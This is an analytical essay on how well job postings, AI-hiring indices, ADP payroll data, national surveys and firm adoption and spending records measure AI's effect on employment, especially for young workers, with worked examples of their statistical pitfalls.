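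Fashion can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of Claude in ads on SEEK, an Australian job site, rose by 274% in one quarter of 2026. Some employers may have started using Claude, while others may have just named a tool they previously called an AI assistant. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) also explains that Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, so a longer list may account for some of the growth in Lightcast's series. Revelio avoids most vague mentions by counting only firms that advertise for "AI integrator" roles.

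### More postings for each hire

AI has also made it easier to post a job, which weakens the link between postings and hiring. In a field experiment on an online labour market, Wiles and Horton (2025, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*) offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but the number of matches did not increase. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic, so job seekers found it harder to spot the serious employers. Wiles and Horton estimate that the losses from job seekers' wasted time were six times as large as the employers' savings.

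*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives slightly different figures. Employers with AI drafts of their job ads were 20% more likely to post and, once they had posted, 18% less likely to hire. If 100 postings used to lead to 40 hires, there would now be 120 postings and about 39 hires. Someone counting only postings would conclude that demand had grown by a fifth. The effect is probably smaller at companies where a manager needs a budget before advertising a job, since writing the ad is only a small part of the effort.

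Wiles suggested to MIT Sloan that platforms charge a small fee for AI drafts of job ads to discourage "ghost posts", ads from employers with no real interest in hiring. Ontario's new rules instead require employers to disclose each vacancy's status, according to Poysa's guide for employers. If employers comply, researchers could use these disclosures to remove some ghost posts from the Ontario data.

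Job seekers also use AI. Cui, Dias and Ye cite a 45% rise in LinkedIn applications in a year, which many people attribute largely to generative AI. A tailored application used to be a sign of a serious candidate, but AI has made one easy to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) uses data from Freelancer.com to show that the link between a tailored application and the employer's choice was about 70% weaker after language models arrived, while the link between the bid price and the employer's choice hardly changed. Employers who struggle to pick a candidate may leave ads open for longer or advertise again, which would raise the number of postings without any rise in demand for workers.

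Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* (2026) reports that employers now need more than five postings on average to make one hire. The ratio has been rising for six years, and sharply since late 2022, so AI can't be the only cause. The July edition of Revelio's tracker gives the increase as 264% in a year, but that figure probably covers a longer period. A 264% rise to five would mean the ratio was about 1.4 a year earlier, which doesn't fit a six-year rise.

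The ratio is approximate. Revelio matches each posting to outside hires for the same kind of role at the same company in the same state, made in the month of the posting or the next five months, so it may miss jobs that take longer to fill. It finds the hires in online professional profiles and misses people who never update theirs. The ratio can also err in the other direction, because a firm may hire several people through one ad. Hampole and colleagues studied employment instead of postings partly for that reason.

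If the number of postings per hire rises even modestly, hiring can fall while postings stay level. At five postings per hire instead of four, 100 postings a month produce 20 hires instead of 25. In June 2026, Indeed's index of all US postings was 101, close to its pre-pandemic level of 100 in February 2020, but in official data hiring was near its level of 11 years earlier, when the labour force was nearly 13 million people smaller.

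Changes in coverage add further errors. Liu and Webber, citing a 2018 page, report that Lightcast's data came from more than 65,000 sources, while Dodini and Smith put the number at more than 220,000. Some of the growth in postings between the two counts may come from Lightcast collecting more of them. Farming, construction, building maintenance and personal service jobs are still scarce in the data. Indeed changed its method in January 2021 and revised its earlier figures, and it still bases its seasonal adjustments on patterns from 2017 to 2019.

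### How an AI-hiring index can rise without more AI hiring

Many hiring indices compare AI jobs with all jobs. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, show that such a ratio cannot by itself reveal whether AI displaces workers. Suppose these are a country's hires in two successive years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-skilled hires | 100 | 100 |
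| All hires | 10,000 | 8,000 |

If AI-skilled hires stay at 100 while total hires fall from 10,000 to 8,000, the AI share of hiring rises from 1% to 1.25%. The share would rise by the same amount if AI-skilled hires grew to 125 and total hires stayed at 10,000. Readers therefore cannot tell from the share alone whether AI-skilled hiring grew or total hiring fell.

The share of job ads that mention AI skills can rise because those ads increase or because total ads fall, and publishing the change in both makes it possible to separate the two effects. Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that ads on SEEK mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while all ads fell by 6.4%. The AI share therefore rose by about 84%. It would have risen by 73% if total ads had stayed the same, so most of the increase came from growth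 in AI ads.

The problem is worse when researchers use a ratio to explain employment, because total hiring affects both. Bertamini and colleagues examine the relative AI hiring index from OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, which uses LinkedIn data. The index, R, is roughly the growth of AI-skilled hiring minus the growth of all hiring. They show that a regression of employment growth, g, on R gives

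coefficient = [(γ − 1) × Cov(H, g) + δ × Var(u) + Cov(u, η)] / Var(R)

Here H is the growth of all hiring, and γ is how strongly AI-skilled hiring moves with it. u is the part of AI-skilled hiring that is unrelated to total hiring, δ is the effect of u on employment, and η is everything else that affects employment. Only the middle term, which contains δ, concerns displacement.

The first term comes from the business cycle. If γ is 0.5 and total hiring falls by 20% in a recession, AI-skilled hiring falls by 10%. The index then rises by about ten points while employment weakens, which looks like displacement even if δ is zero. If γ is above one, the bias has the opposite sign. The last term covers shocks that affect both AI hiring and employment, such as a rise in interest rates that hurts AI start-ups and builders.

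A researcher who has only the index and employment figures has one equation with three unknowns: γ, δ and the shared shocks. Adding data from more years or countries does not help. If OECD.AI also published total hiring, researchers could calculate γ and remove the first term. The shared shocks would remain, and the estimate could get worse if the two biases had been offsetting each other.

Bertamini and colleagues also ran the regression, using 24 European countries from 2019 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation higher index was associated with employment growth 0.47 percentage points lower (95% interval −0.97 to +0.02). The smallest effect the data could reliably detect was between 0.86 and 2.13 points, or 1.8 to 4.5 times the estimate. This threshold is high because a few countries with extreme values provide most of the information, and the 24 countries together provide only about as much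 as two to five independent ones. The estimate is −0.35 without Türkiye and −0.73 without Estonia.

Bertamini and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison partly restates the lack of statistical significance, because both numbers come from the same regression. But even if all 24 countries counted fully, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.70 points, larger than any documented effect of earlier waves of automation, so a finding of no effect would have been just as uninformative. In a second sample, from 2021 to 2025, the relationship disappears when they leave out 2021, the year a redesign of the European labour force survey disrupted the employment figures.

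The index is more useful for timing. Its median across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023 and rose to 6.8 in 2024 and 8.0 in 2025, so AI-skilled hiring has recently grown faster than hiring in general. But the index is not stable between downloads. Bertamini and colleagues had two versions, which correlated at only 0.45 and had opposite signs in at least 81 of the 208 country-years found in both. OECD.AI had published no notice of a change. A forecast question based on this index should therefore specify which download will settle it.

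## Payroll headcounts by age and occupation

Payroll records count people whom firms actually employ, so they avoid the main weakness of job postings, which is that some are never filled. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known payroll study of AI, comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and uses records from the payroll company ADP. It found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The title refers to the possibility that AI may affect young workers before anyone else.

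### The ADP panel

ADP runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a client joining or leaving ADP does not look like a change in employment. They count full-time workers under 70, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. ADP matches job titles to occupations, which the researchers sort into five groups by β, the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*.

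The exposure groups contain equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed group had 38.3% of the jobs and the least exposed had 6.4%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month.

The panel also overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations relative to the US economy. Because it includes only firms that survived, its employment grew faster, by 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1% for all US payrolls.

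ADP has no job title for about 30% of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill the gaps with the same person's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next known one. With this method, young workers' employment in the most exposed group fell by 12%. It fell by 8% when they filled no gaps, and by 7% when they used only earlier occupations. They say their findings do not depend on this choice. Employment does fall in all three cases, but the size of the decline varies considerably.

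Filling in missing job titles from later records may exaggerate the fall in headcount. A worker with no title in 2022 can get one from a 2024 record, but a worker hired in June 2026 has no later record, so the counts for the final months probably omit more people. The omissions should affect exposed and less exposed occupations similarly, so the gap between them is probably more reliable than the size of the fall.

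### Where the 19% comes from

The table sets young workers' employment in November 2022 to 100.

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 100 | 89 |
| Three less exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the less exposed ones, they would have reached 110 instead of 89, so they are about 19% short (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% does not measure the share of young workers in exposed jobs who lost them.

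The two exposed groups held 57% of this age group's jobs at the start, so their decline cut youth employment by about 6%. Growth in the other groups made up for most of that, and total youth employment fell by 2%. Workers of this age held 7.4% of all jobs in the dashboard's sample. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be about 0.9% of the sample's employment (7.4% × 57% × 21%), which is easy to miss in total employment figures.

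Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13%, using data to July 2025, and 16%, using data to September 2025. These are not comparable with the 19%, because they come from regressions that adjust for firm-level shocks and the 19% has no such adjustment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) explains that the adjustment removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's workers, such as a fall in orders. On the unadjusted measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

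The firm-adjusted estimate has since weakened for the most exposed group. In the August 2025 version, it was a fall of 11.7 log points (for small changes, a log point is close to one per cent). With newer data and better occupation matching, but the same rules for selecting firms, the fall is 5.3 log points and no longer statistically significant. Looser selection rules give a statistically significant fall of 6.8 log points. For the second most exposed group, the estimated fall is now 12.8 log points, up from 10.5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the change also shifted attention to an estimate that had grown, and away from one that had shrunk for the most exposed group.

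### Fewer hires, not more exits

Headcount can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 at all ages. Layoffs caused by AI would tend to raise separations in exposed occupations, but among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed one. A gap in hiring between these two groups opened up after 2022.

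A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this gap even without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and headcounts just above that age depend heavily on new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a similar gap appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, where young workers' reliance on new hiring differs less between exposed and less exposed jobs.

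Weaker hiring also reduces headcount gradually. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 every year and they all stay, so it employs 400 people aged 22 to 25. It then permanently cuts its yearly intake to 80. The number of young workers falls to 380 after one year, then to 360, 340 and finally 320. The decline lasts four years even though the firm changed its policy only once. In practice, young workers change jobs often, which shortens the adjustment, but a widening gap in headcount can still partly reflect old hiring decisions.

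### The link to automation

The most direct evidence for AI's involvement comes from combining the payroll data with the Anthropic Economic Index. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regressed each occupation's employment growth on three measures of Claude use: how much people use it for the occupation's tasks, how much of that use is automation, and how much is complementary. Including all three shows how each relates to employment growth when the other two are held constant.

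For workers aged 22 to 25, an occupation one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10% lower employment growth. The difference was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30, and there was no significant relationship for older workers. Complementary use had no significant relationship with young workers' employment and a positive one of about 2% for workers aged 41 to 49. More recent usage data gave similar results, with about 8% lower growth for the youngest workers.

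This is fairly good evidence, because few other explanations predict a link to automation in particular. But the usage data date from 2025 and later, after much of the decline had happened, so firms might have stopped hiring juniors first and handed the juniors' tasks to Claude afterward. The data also cover only Claude's customers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. A new accountant knows the rules, but an experienced one also knows which clients tend to leave things out. They had an AI model score more than 7,000 job titles on both kinds of knowledge, and found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. But this relationship was no longer significant once they controlled for the share of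 workers with degrees, so it may only reflect weak employment in graduate jobs.

### Testing the rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed groups while controlling for other characteristics of the occupations. They used firms with ADP records going back to 2018.

| Controlling for | Difference in growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
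|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | −25 to −9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −20 to +1 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, call the AI explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring flawed. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) summarises their argument that new workers usually suffer most in a slowdown, because firms stop hiring and fewer people quit. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They accept that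 rates affect overall employment but doubt that rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

The interest-rate control hardly changes the estimate, but it is a weak test. It relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, such as construction, which is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. The control could easily miss the effect of higher rates on office jobs in 2022.

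The timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening as rates levelled off and then fell. "Whatever it is, it's not going away," Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026). Because headcount adjusts slowly, some of the widening could still come from hiring cuts in 2022 and 2023. But young workers change jobs often, so a one-off cut should have had most of its effect by now. The continued widening therefore suggests a cause that is still operating, which could be AI or the persistently low hiring that the economist Torsten Slok blames, according to Fortune.

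The technology slump is probably the weakest of the rival explanations for the gap. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. If this explained the gap, excluding those firms should remove most of it, but the estimate for young workers becomes only slightly smaller. Excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate essentially the same.

Firms may be reluctant to hire beginners into remote jobs, where nobody can train them in person. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and the junior share of hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to replicate this with ADP data and found that the link remained. After accounting for remote work, an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI had a junior hiring share 1.5 percentage points lower by 2025, relative to 2019.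 Remote work itself had a small positive association with the junior share.

Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and define "junior" by the seniority of the role, while the Stanford team uses ADP payroll data and defines it by age. A 24-year-old in a mid-level job therefore counts as junior only in the Stanford analysis. The ADP result is also noisy, because the equivalent estimate for 2018, before ChatGPT existed, was −0.6 points, about the same as in 2022. The disagreement remains unresolved, although the main ADP gap also appears in occupations that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

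**Education.** Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate, from 17.9 to 9.1 points, and leaves it marginally significant. Among firms tracked since 2021 instead of 2018, the same control lowers the estimate from 19.3 to 5.9 points, which is not significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that education may instead be how AI has its effect, since AI is good at what people learn through formal education. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect they want to measure.

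It is hard to tell from these data whether AI or a general slump in graduate jobs reduced young workers' employment. In every occupation in the group least exposed to AI, at most 35% of workers have degrees, so that group has no graduate occupations to use for comparison. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. A general slump in graduate jobs would produce this pattern, but so would AI if it affected most graduate work. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, which is hard to explain by a problem specific to graduates.

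Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, but causes they have not measured could reduce the lower estimate further.

**Trends before ChatGPT.** The most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the earlier rise by November 2022 and about 17 came afterwards. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

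This is a good argument that something other than the end of the boom contributed to the decline, but the speed of the decline is not clear evidence that AI was the cause. A fall of 13 points over roughly 29 months is 0.45 points a month, and a fall of 17 points over the next 43 months is 0.40. On these rough figures, the decline was no faster after ChatGPT than before it. If AI explains all of the later fall, its effect began just as the pandemic correction ended and caused a decline at almost the same pace. The effect would also have had to start early, which SIEPR finds surprising because models in 2022 were so limited. It seems more likely that other causes explain much of the decline in 2023 and that AI became more important later.

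In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet determine whether AI is responsible for the gap. Their best argument for AI's role is the combination of the age pattern and the link to automation, which interest rates, remote work and education do not naturally predict.

### A much smaller gap in the national survey

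The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed in the ADP data, compared with 2.2 points less in the survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so the estimate is consistent with no gap. When the survey is limited to full-time employees, as in the ADP data, the gap is 1.9 points.

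Comparing the gaps by sector shows where the two sources disagree. The survey figures are for full-time employees.

| Sector | ADP | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |

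The close agreement in professional, information and financial services is encouraging, because these sectors employ many people in highly exposed jobs. The share of young workers in these sectors is higher in ADP's data than nationally (34% against about 22%), but this explains little of the overall difference, since applying the survey's sector shares to ADP's gaps would only reduce it from about 13 points to about 11.

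In education, health and public administration, the ADP data and the survey differ mostly on jobs with little AI exposure. Young workers' employment in the least exposed group grew by 15% in the ADP data but fell by 12% in the survey. In the most exposed group, it grew by 7% in the ADP data and 13% in the survey. The dispute is therefore partly about employment in the comparison group, which may include jobs such as cleaners and care workers.

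For 2024, the Census Bureau changed the population estimates it uses to weight the survey's responses, and advised researchers to avoid comparing totals across years where possible. Counting respondents without weights increases the survey's gap from 2.2 to 4.7 points, which is still only about a third of ADP's figure.

The ADP gap has probably been larger than the national one, perhaps much larger, so forecasters should not apply the 19% figure to the whole country. Jobs may also have moved to firms outside the panel, such as start-ups. But the survey comparison ends in 2024, and the ADP gap between the most and least exposed groups has since grown to 20.5 points. Survey data for later years would show whether the national gap has grown too.

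### Other headcount evidence

The monthly Current Population Survey is faster, but its sample is too small to track employment by both age and occupation. It covers about 60,000 households and includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month. Estimates for such small groups often change by 20% or more from month to month, so a real decline of 10% would be hard to detect.

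The survey is more useful for larger groups. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used it to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They expected any effect of AI to be easiest to detect then, because graduate unemployment is especially high in summer and AI use at work had become common. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but aren't looking made the unemployment rate nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase. They did find some evidence that unemployment rose more in occupations suited to remote work.

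These results suggest that a crisis for graduates is unlikely, but they do not contradict the ADP study. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed but does not appear in the payroll count for programmers. The shop job also widens the ADP gap if it is in the comparison group.

Government records offer a partial check on ADP's payroll data. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau found that hiring of early-career workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, although after adjustment some of the trends may have begun earlier. Tucker also found that exposure to interest rates explained little of the decline in young workers' employment. These data are more representative than ADP's, but they classify workers by industry and state instead of occupation, so a bank's junior analyst and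 its security guard would be treated as equally exposed.

Studies that pool all ages mostly find little effect. The Yale Budget Lab's 2026 work found little relationship between exposure and changes in total employment, and a follow-up that allowed for other differences between occupations found none. This fits the ADP results, since the missing jobs are less than 1% of employment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed sectors. Junior jobs could still have fallen in those sectors, because a growing software company might hire more salespeople and fewer trainee programmers.

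Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Bouke Klein Teeselink that found falling entry-level employment in exposed jobs in Britain. The age pattern also appears in Denmark, but there it is unrelated to whether a worker's firm encourages AI use. This is a serious problem for the AI explanation, because a decline caused by AI should generally be larger at firms that use more of it.

### What the gap can reveal about deployment

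The ADP study has no data on which firms use AI, because the records are anonymous. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead grouped US states by Claude use relative to workforce size. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. This fits the AI explanation, but states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology firms and remote work. The decline was about 21% in the West, for example, compared with 7% in the South.

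Payroll data can at most detect AI deployment that reduces the need for junior staff, and only if those people don't find other jobs in the same occupation. If a bank gives every experienced analyst an AI assistant and keeps them all, its payroll headcount doesn't change.

Hiring rates are more useful than headcounts for forecasting because they respond sooner. If the headcount gap kept growing after the hiring gap stopped widening, the growth would mostly reflect earlier hiring decisions.

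It also helps to track 26- to 30-year-olds alongside 22- to 25-year-olds. Richardson reported in a *Canaries Dashboard* update for ADP that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. In Richardson's next update, the July decline was 3%, the 34th month of decline in a row, while employment in the least exposed jobs was flat. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, employment fell by 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose by 1.8% in the least exposed. The yearly gap between the two job groups was therefore larger for the older workers (3.9 percentage points) than for the younger ones (3.0).

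This could mean AI has begun to affect more experienced staff. It could also be an effect of ageing, because the people firms did not hire at 24 in 2023 are now missing from the 27-year-olds on payroll. Data on separations could help distinguish the two. If separations rose among exposed workers in their late twenties, firms would be losing people they had already trained, which missing hires from earlier years cannot explain.

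Small changes in the dashboard deserve little weight. Over the past year, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 4.2 points for men but 1.8 for women, mainly because employment of women in the least exposed jobs fell by 3.6% (Stanford Digital Economy Lab figures). The gap can narrow in this way without any change in AI use in exposed jobs. The dashboard also moves its five-year window forward every month, which changes the set of firms it follows, so a forecast question that relies on it should specify the release as well as the month.

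## Headcounts at firms known to have adopted AI

ADP's payroll records show whom a firm employs but not whether it uses AI. Three research teams have tried to identify firms that have adopted AI and track their staffing. One found more junior jobs at some adopters, another found fewer, and the third found no relationship. The teams define adoption differently, which greatly affects their results.

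### Why there is no single adoption rate

In late 2025 and early 2026, estimates of AI adoption by US firms ranged from 18% to 78%. The low figure, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), is the share of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey that used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The high figure is from a November 2025 survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Payment records are closer to the executive surveys than to the Census figure. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* reports that 50.4% of its customers paid for AI in March 2026.

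*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes the differences mainly to which firms the surveys reach and how they count them. Large firms adopt AI more often. Those with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of US firms, so they barely affect the Census figure, but they employ 56% of workers and so strongly affect the 78% figure, which weights firms by their number of employees. For example, an economy might have 99 firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 1,010. If 17 of the small firms and the large one use AI, 18% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 59% of workers.

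In the real data, however, weighting explains only a small part of the gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, adoption rises from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the two surveys. Question wording and the choice of respondents therefore probably matter more than Allen suggests.

Measured AI adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Allen calculates that when the Census Bureau introduced a wider question in November 2025, measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The old question covered only the use of AI in producing goods or services, so a furniture maker that used AI to write adverts but not to make furniture could have answered no to it and yes to the new one.

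Respondents also differ in what they know and what they want to report. In late 2025, about 10% of firms in the Census survey said they did not know whether they used AI. Senior executives may know more about projects across the firm, but Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report AI use. They can also have a low threshold for what counts as "use". More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey regularly used AI themselves, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

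Payment records don't depend on anyone's memory or opinion, but they miss some AI use. The Ramp AI Index counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that this excludes free tools and AI features inside other software. It also wrongly says the index shows that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, when the index covers only Ramp's customers. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* permanently counts a firm as an adopter once it has paid for AI. Adoption by that definition cannot fall even if every firm cancels its subscription, so JPMorganChase also counts current users.

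### Adoption in late 2026

The Census figure rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it averaged 40.7% over the six survey rounds to early October. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) recalls a widely shared chart from September 2025 that seemed to show adoption falling at large firms, a decline that would have been a very poor basis for a forecast.

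The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, when an executive order required it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new question includes a note that the term was formerly AI. It also gives different examples, such as coding and marketing, which may help some firms recognise their own use. Measured adoption was 24.2% in the first round with the new wording and 25.0% in the second. At the summer's pace of about half a point a round, it would have been about 25.1% and then 25.6%. The new wording may have lowered the figure by up to a point, though random variation could explain a difference of that size. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms now answer that they don't know.

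The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which is a useful leading indicator. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and Allen finds that actual use matched that by the end of June. Around the turn of 2026, firms' answers implied adoption of 22% within six months, and the July figures were 21.5% and 21.8%. Between December and May, at most 23% expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), but use had reached 25.0% by 1 November. Three comparisons are too few to establish a stable relationship, but firms' expectations predict adoption more directly than a benchmark does.

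*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Ramp's index of AI adoption reached 56.8% in October 2026. Ramp changed its method in June, so part of the rise since March may not reflect greater adoption. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* says the company will now focus on how intensively firms use AI, because the share using it "is rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own index contradicts this, since it is far below 100% and rose by only one percentage point in the latest month.

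Even so, the intensity of a firm's AI use is a better measure to track than adoption, because an adoption rate counts light and heavy users alike. The median firm in Ramp's October data spent $16.32 per employee on AI that month, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

Spending is an imperfect measure of deployment because prices change. Total AI spending rose by 1.65% in October, while the average price per million tokens fell by 21%. If firms bought all their AI by the token at that price, their use would have grown by about 29%. The true figure is uncertain because firms also buy subscriptions, but use can grow rapidly while spending stays nearly flat.

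### Firms that spend on AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to Revelio Labs' headcounts for 21,559 US firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, which excludes one-off experiments. The third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee in those three months are classed as "high-intensity", and the rest as "low-intensity".

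In the year before firms adopted AI, headcount grew by 8.9% at the median heavy spender and 5.4% at the median light spender, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted it. Adopters also pay more, employ more engineers, and are more likely to have venture capital (34% against 9.5%). Simply comparing adopters with non-adopters would therefore count growth that was already under way as an effect of AI.

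To reduce this problem, Kharazian and colleagues compare each adopter with firms that will adopt later and spend at a similar rate. For example, they might compare a firm that adopts in March 2024 with one that adopts in March 2025, using only the months before the second firm adopts. This is a form of difference-in-differences in which groups start at different times.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
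|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Estimated effect on total headcount | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Estimated effect on entry-level headcount | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |

The effects are averages over the first two years after adoption. Heavy spenders expanded in engineering, sales, administration and customer service, so the growth was not limited to staff who build or run AI systems. This is evidence that intensive AI use does not always reduce employment, at least at firms of this kind.

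The 10.2% increase applies only to heavy spenders, which employed about 5% of the people who worked at adopting firms, based on the number of firms and their average size. At a firm of 27 people, that increase is about three jobs. The finding of "no effect" for light spenders is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from a loss of almost 4% to a gain of more than 2%.

Because intensity is defined as spending per employee, the comparison between heavy and light spenders is also partly a comparison between small and large firms. A five-person firm that just meets the $100 threshold spends $20 per employee, seven times the average for light spenders, while a 200-person firm that just meets it spends 50 cents per employee.

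The growth looks too large to be mainly an effect of AI. The estimated gap in headcount at heavy spenders was about 7% after six months, 32% after eighteen and 57% after two years, though the last figure is very uncertain. For a firm of 27 people, 57% is about 15 extra employees, who would cost around $1.9 million a year at these firms' average salary. The same firm would pay about $11,000 a year for AI at the heavy spenders' initial rate. New investment or a successful product would explain the growth more easily, although AI could be worth far more than it costs.

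The choice of comparison firms may also exaggerate the later estimates. Estimating the effect two years after adoption requires comparison firms that adopted at least two years later. Those firms are probably more like non-adopters than firms that adopted only a few months later are. The gap between adopters and comparison firms could therefore widen with time even if AI had no effect.

Kharazian and colleagues check whether the groups were already diverging in the year before adoption. Three of the eleven monthly gaps they tested in heavy spenders' total headcount were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one in twenty. The result is clearer in the information sector (which includes software and media), where heavy spenders grew by 13.4% and there were no significant gaps beforehand. The estimate was not statistically significant in any other group of sectors.

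Similar headcount trends before adoption do not rule out an event that causes both adoption and hiring. Suppose one start-up raises money in January, buys AI in March and hires through the summer, while another does the same a year later. Both are stable before they raise money, so they look like a good match. The first start-up grows faster than the second after it adopts AI, even if the investment caused all of its growth.

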